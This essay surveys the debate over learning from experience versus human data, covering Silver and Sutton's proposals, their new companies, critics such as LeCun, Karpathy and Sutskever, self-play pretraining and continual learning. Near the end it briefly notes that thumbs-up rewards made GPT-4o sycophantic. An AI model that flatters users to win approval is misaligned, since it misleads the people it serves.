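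The agent would have one long *stream* of experience instead of a series of short, separate conversations. A language tutor could follow a student for years, notice gaps and change its methods. It could also take steps that look bad today but help the student later, which a system that aims only to answer the current question has no reason to do.

The agent's actions and observations would be *grounded* in the world, meaning that it would act on things directly as well as talk to people. It might run code, read environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

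Its rewards would also be *grounded*, meaning that they measure what an action led to. Silver and Sutton call the raters' verdicts in ordinary RLHF prejudgement, and argue that they stop an agent from discovering anything its raters don't appreciate. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. Human opinion can therefore count as experience, as long as it describes a consequence.

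Finally, the agent would reason in ways it had found useful rather than copied from people. Silver and Sutton imagine training models on human thought from earlier periods. A model trained on thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got past each stage by making predictions and testing them. An agent could do the same by using a *world model* to predict the results of its actions and correcting the model when the predictions fail.

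Their best example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL, a thousand times as many. But because the system started from human proofs, it is equally good evidence for beginning with human data and then adding experience.

One premise of Silver and Sutton's essay was that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That roughly fitted OpenAI's base models at the time, but those models have improved much faster since early 2026.

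### Sutton's objections to language models

In his interview with Patel, Sutton makes the blunter claim that language models are a dead end. He argues that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. His second objection is that they have no goal. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, and Sutton replied that it doesn't count because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against. His third objection is that unexpected events don't change a model while it is in use.

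The objection about goals applies to pretraining, but much less to the training that follows. A coding agent trained on whether its program passes the tests has a definition of success, even if the tests are imperfect. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He called mathematics a special case because a machine can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step, but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

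His point about prediction is stronger than it first appears. The RL update for agents usually skips the text that tools send back, so the agent learns which commands tend to earn a reward, but the update doesn't directly train it to predict what a command will do. It may learn some of this anyway, because human text contains many records of people doing things and describing the results.

### The case for starting with text

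Patel argues that imitation and RL complement each other, because imitation supplies the early successes that rewards then strengthen. The main laboratories train models this way, and even DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a base model trained on human writing.

Patel also drew on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. An Arctic hunter has to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No one could work all of this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps improves a step. Patel concluded that what sets humans apart depends first on imitation.

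Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called it a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction, which humans share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes without any examples of the right movement. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, similarly told Sequoia that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, so each speaker has to find the right movements alone.

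The "Paris" example, however, supports both sides. A child needs trial and error to find the right movements, but other people supply the sound to aim for. Copying that sound narrows the search, which the child then completes through practice. This is close to Patel's view of how pretraining and RL work together.

Patel pressed Sutton on why a language model couldn't at least be the starting point. Sutton answered that one can always begin with human knowledge, but that in practice it has "always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach. He also expects the question to matter less in time, because once one machine has learned about the world, its makers can copy it and let the copy continue learning. He thinks this will be far more useful than learning from people, though it doesn't settle how the first machine should start.

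### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each left their employers to pursue this approach. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver, who had led much of Google DeepMind's work on RL, wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI". His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April. Kahn (2026) reports that this was Europe's largest first round of venture funding and that it valued the company at about $5 billion. The investors include the British government, which says in its announcement that the company's agents will discover new knowledge for themselves (Sovereign AI, 2026).

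In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel. He says it provided an amazing shortcut, but only a system that learns for itself can keep improving without limit. He says he left DeepMind because this work needs a laboratory devoted entirely to it. Two of his investors, Huang and Lin, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining.

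The company made a deal in June for computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Kahn reports that four of six senior recruits were Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, and that three of those four had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, which appeared after those appointments, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, most likely in games or simulated worlds. Learning without human data has already worked in those settings, so a result there would do little to settle the dispute unless the skills carried over to something else.

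Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving games programmer John Carmack's company. In the announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. This view is gloomier than that of "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which held that existing technology was a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. But it is consistent with his remarks at a 2025 conference, where, according to galtay, he named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck.

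Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that current memory chips would probably need more than 20 watts just to store the parameters. Sutton answers that computers double in efficiency about every 18 months, or improve about 100-fold in ten years. At that rate, a design that needs 2,000 watts today would need about 20 in ten years.

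The design predates the company. *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, describes an agent that creates its own abstractions in five steps. It picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns a skill that does so, learns to predict where the skill leads, and plans with those predictions. A robot might thus learn to treat "get to the lift" as one action instead of thousands of small movements. When Sutton and Javed spoke to Sequoia, they were still assembling a small first team. They described a plan and "inklings" of how to carry it out, rather than results.

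### Reward as a small part of learning

LeCun disagrees with both camps. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict observations, without labels from people, is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and RL is the cherry. He based the proportions on how much information each kind of learning provides. A reward provides a few bits once in a while, but a machine predicting missing parts of a video can learn from millions of bits.

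Language models fit these proportions fairly well, since pretraining supplies most of their information and RL comes last. LeCun still criticizes them too. In his later talks, he has argued for machines that learn a world model, largely from video and other sensory data, and use it to plan. He would keep RL for cases where a plan fails and the model needs correcting. According to FutureSearch, his company, AMI, is the only other billion-dollar start-up of its generation that departs so far from the language-model approach.

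LeCun and Sutton disagree less than LeCun's cake analogy suggests. Sutton told Patel that an agent needs a policy, a value function, a way to perceive its situation and a model of what its actions lead to. The agent learns the model from everything it senses, and reward is "a small, crucial part" of that model. So when Sutton says that intelligence comes from RL, he means that the agent should gather knowledge by acting and use it to get more reward, not that most knowledge comes from rewards.

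Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had worked on language models, also criticized RL. In an October 2025 interview, he compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. He objected that it uses one final score to reinforce every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. A person, he said, would review the attempt and work out which parts had helped. But he added that the methods before RL were much worse, so he wanted something better than RL, not a return to plain imitation.

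The following month, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, asked why models did so well on tests but still made elementary mistakes in ordinary use. One of his explanations was that developers design RL tasks with the tests in mind. He compared the resulting models to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but may have a less successful career than a more talented student who practised for 100. In his view, models generalise much worse than people do. He thought better value functions could make RL more efficient. Like Sutton, he imagined a future system that would learn each job by doing it.

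Both interviews came before the rapid gains of 2026. Those gains show that an inefficient method can achieve a lot when developers spend enough on it, although RL's share of the improvement is uncertain.

### Can human data trap a learner?

Silver offered WIRED a thought experiment about a language model released in a world where everyone believes the earth is flat. If it couldn't interact with the real world, it would go on believing this, however much it improved its own code. That seems right, but the model has both false beliefs and no way to test them. An agent that had read the same books but could also time eclipses and watch ships disappear over the horizon would have evidence against those beliefs. The thought experiment shows that a learner needs contact with the world, but not that it is better off without the books.

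Human data could still do harm if it made the right idea so improbable that the agent never tried it. In Go, for example, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero needed less than a day to overtake an identical network trained on human games. In a 2026 chess experiment by Shen and colleagues, however, models that had studied more human games improved faster once RL began. The two results are compatible, since human games may speed up learning at first and become a limit only at a level that small models never reach. Starting from human text has also not stopped OpenAI's models from producing new mathematics.

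*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model can get with no human data. The experiment started with two small networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short computer programs in a very simple language that can express any computation. When run, the programs produce strings of bytes. The learner practises predicting each next byte, much as a language model predicts the next token. RL trains the generator to write programs that are useful to the learner.

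The hard part was designing the generator's reward. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was difficult to predict, but a generator could have earned that reward by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead based the reward on how strongly a program's output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they had moved over the second half of training so far. A program the learner has mastered gives hardly any push, and pure noise pushes in unrelated directions, so both score low. Programs that build on what the learner has recently learned score highest.

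The learner got better at predicting English text, images and music, although it never trained on any of them. Its error fell along a smooth curve as computation increased, at rates similar to those of models trained directly on such data. The generator also rediscovered some mathematics. It had produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas writing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average.

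Cowsik and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model and E is the error that no amount of training can remove. D_u is the amount of universal structure the model has learned, meaning patterns such as repetition and nesting that appear in every kind of data. D_c is the amount of contingent information it has, meaning facts about one particular world, such as the name of a capital city. A, B, C and the exponents are constants. Self-play can increase D_u without limit but adds nothing to D_c, so the third term never shrinks.

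This partly supports Silver. A machine can generate some of its own training material and select which exercises are worth doing. Javed had told Sequoia that with synthetic data, human experts always make that choice. But the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and R1-Zero's base model was about 27,000 times as large. Artificial sentences from a hand-designed grammar were still better preparation for text and computer code. The researchers also used small samples of real text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to train the networks. They don't present the method as a replacement for natural data, since facts have to come from the world they describe. The learner itself also learned by prediction, and reward was used only to select what it studied.

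A second result deserves less weight. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) says that a model from Induction Labs trained on experience it had found for itself, then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks. The article reads like promotion, and a win on one benchmark doesn't show how general the method is.

The trap that Sutton and Javed describe in most detail is institutional. Javed told Sequoia that a new approach will do worse than language models before it does better, and that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept this. He may well be right, and that is a good reason for someone to fund the alternative, but it isn't evidence that the alternative will work.

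### Learning during use

*Continual learning* means that a system keeps changing its parameters as it works, which today's chatbots mostly don't do. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a model won't remember in a second conversation what a user taught it in the first, unless it has written itself notes.

Sutton and Javed argue from the *big world hypothesis*, their term for the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds. No training set can cover the habits of one client or the wear in one robot's motors. Every agent has to rely on rough approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their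 feet.

The technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned, so learning one new thing can damage many old ones. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". One part of his cure is to learn a separate step size for every parameter. Suppose a new example gives two parameters the same gradient of 5. At a shared step size of 0.1, both would move by 0.5. If the first parameter supports a lot of old knowledge, the network can learn to give it a step size of 0.0001, so that it moves by only 0.0005 while the second adapts. The other part, an algorithm called *continual backprop*, regularly adds new units with random parameters, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with.

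Javed doesn't think developers can simply apply these algorithms to an existing model, because a model would have to learn from the start of its training how to keep learning. But he has no objection to training a new language model with them, and he told Sequoia that developers can do as much pretraining as they like. He said "the only point with the big disagreement" is that they don't let the model learn afterwards. On this account, Oak Lab objects much more to frozen parameters than to human text, so its position differs from that of Ineffable, which plans to do without pretraining.

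The practice already exists in a limited form. Javed cites two models from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor collects data from many users and then updates each shared model in one batch. Large batches reduce forgetting, but an individual can't teach such a model anything specific. Updating after release also creates a safety problem that Sutton and Javed don't discuss with Sequoia, because any safety test done before release was run on an earlier version of the model.

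RL isn't automatically the solution either. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that RL's standard assumptions, starting with the Markov decision process, conflict with continual learning and may be holding it back.

Progress in 2026 counts against the strongest version of Sutton's argument. METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete have recently grown about tenfold a year, without continual learning of the kind he describes. Notes and long prompts have evidently achieved much of what he expects to require changing parameters. But the tasks in such tests have to be self-contained, so that every model starts from the same position. The big world hypothesis is about jobs that depend on months of getting to know a company and its customers, which tests of separate tasks hardly measure.

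### Are real-world rewards plentiful?

Silver and Sutton expect no shortage of grounded rewards. They list dozens of quantities that an agent could learn from, including profit, energy use, crop yields, exam results and hunger. In one of their examples, a science agent tries to reduce global warming and gets its reward from carbon dioxide measurements.

A measurable quantity isn't necessarily a reward that an agent can learn from. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends on billions of people's decisions, takes years to respond, and would barely change because of anything one agent did. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, which is easy with a mathematics problem but impossible with the only atmosphere we have, or with one person's year of exercise. An agent can avoid these problems by practising in a simulator, but Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation of the world is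 microscopic compared with the real thing. He and Javed would rather have the agent learn its own model from experience and correct it continually, which assumes that continual learning has been solved.

Patel raised the problem of delayed rewards, giving the example of a start-up that might pay off once in ten years. Sutton answered that temporal-difference learning would let a founder who signs a first customer learn from the company's improved prospects without waiting for its sale.

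This works once the value function is roughly right. A chess program can learn one by finishing millions of games, but a founder sees very few companies through to the end. People can still judge a company's prospects, largely because they have heard how other companies fared, and that knowledge is human data. An agent without it would have to complete many ventures before its estimates of progress were useful.

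Developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that good rewards are still scarce. They spend heavily on building artificial environments, and where no program can check the work, they rely on AI graders, which judge an answer before anyone has used it. Even the most plentiful real-life signals are flawed. Silver and Sutton's list includes "likes", and a very similar signal, users' thumbs-up ratings, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025. Letting users correct the reward helps little when results are slow to appear, and it may take decades to find out whether a scientific theory is right or a change in economic policy has worked.
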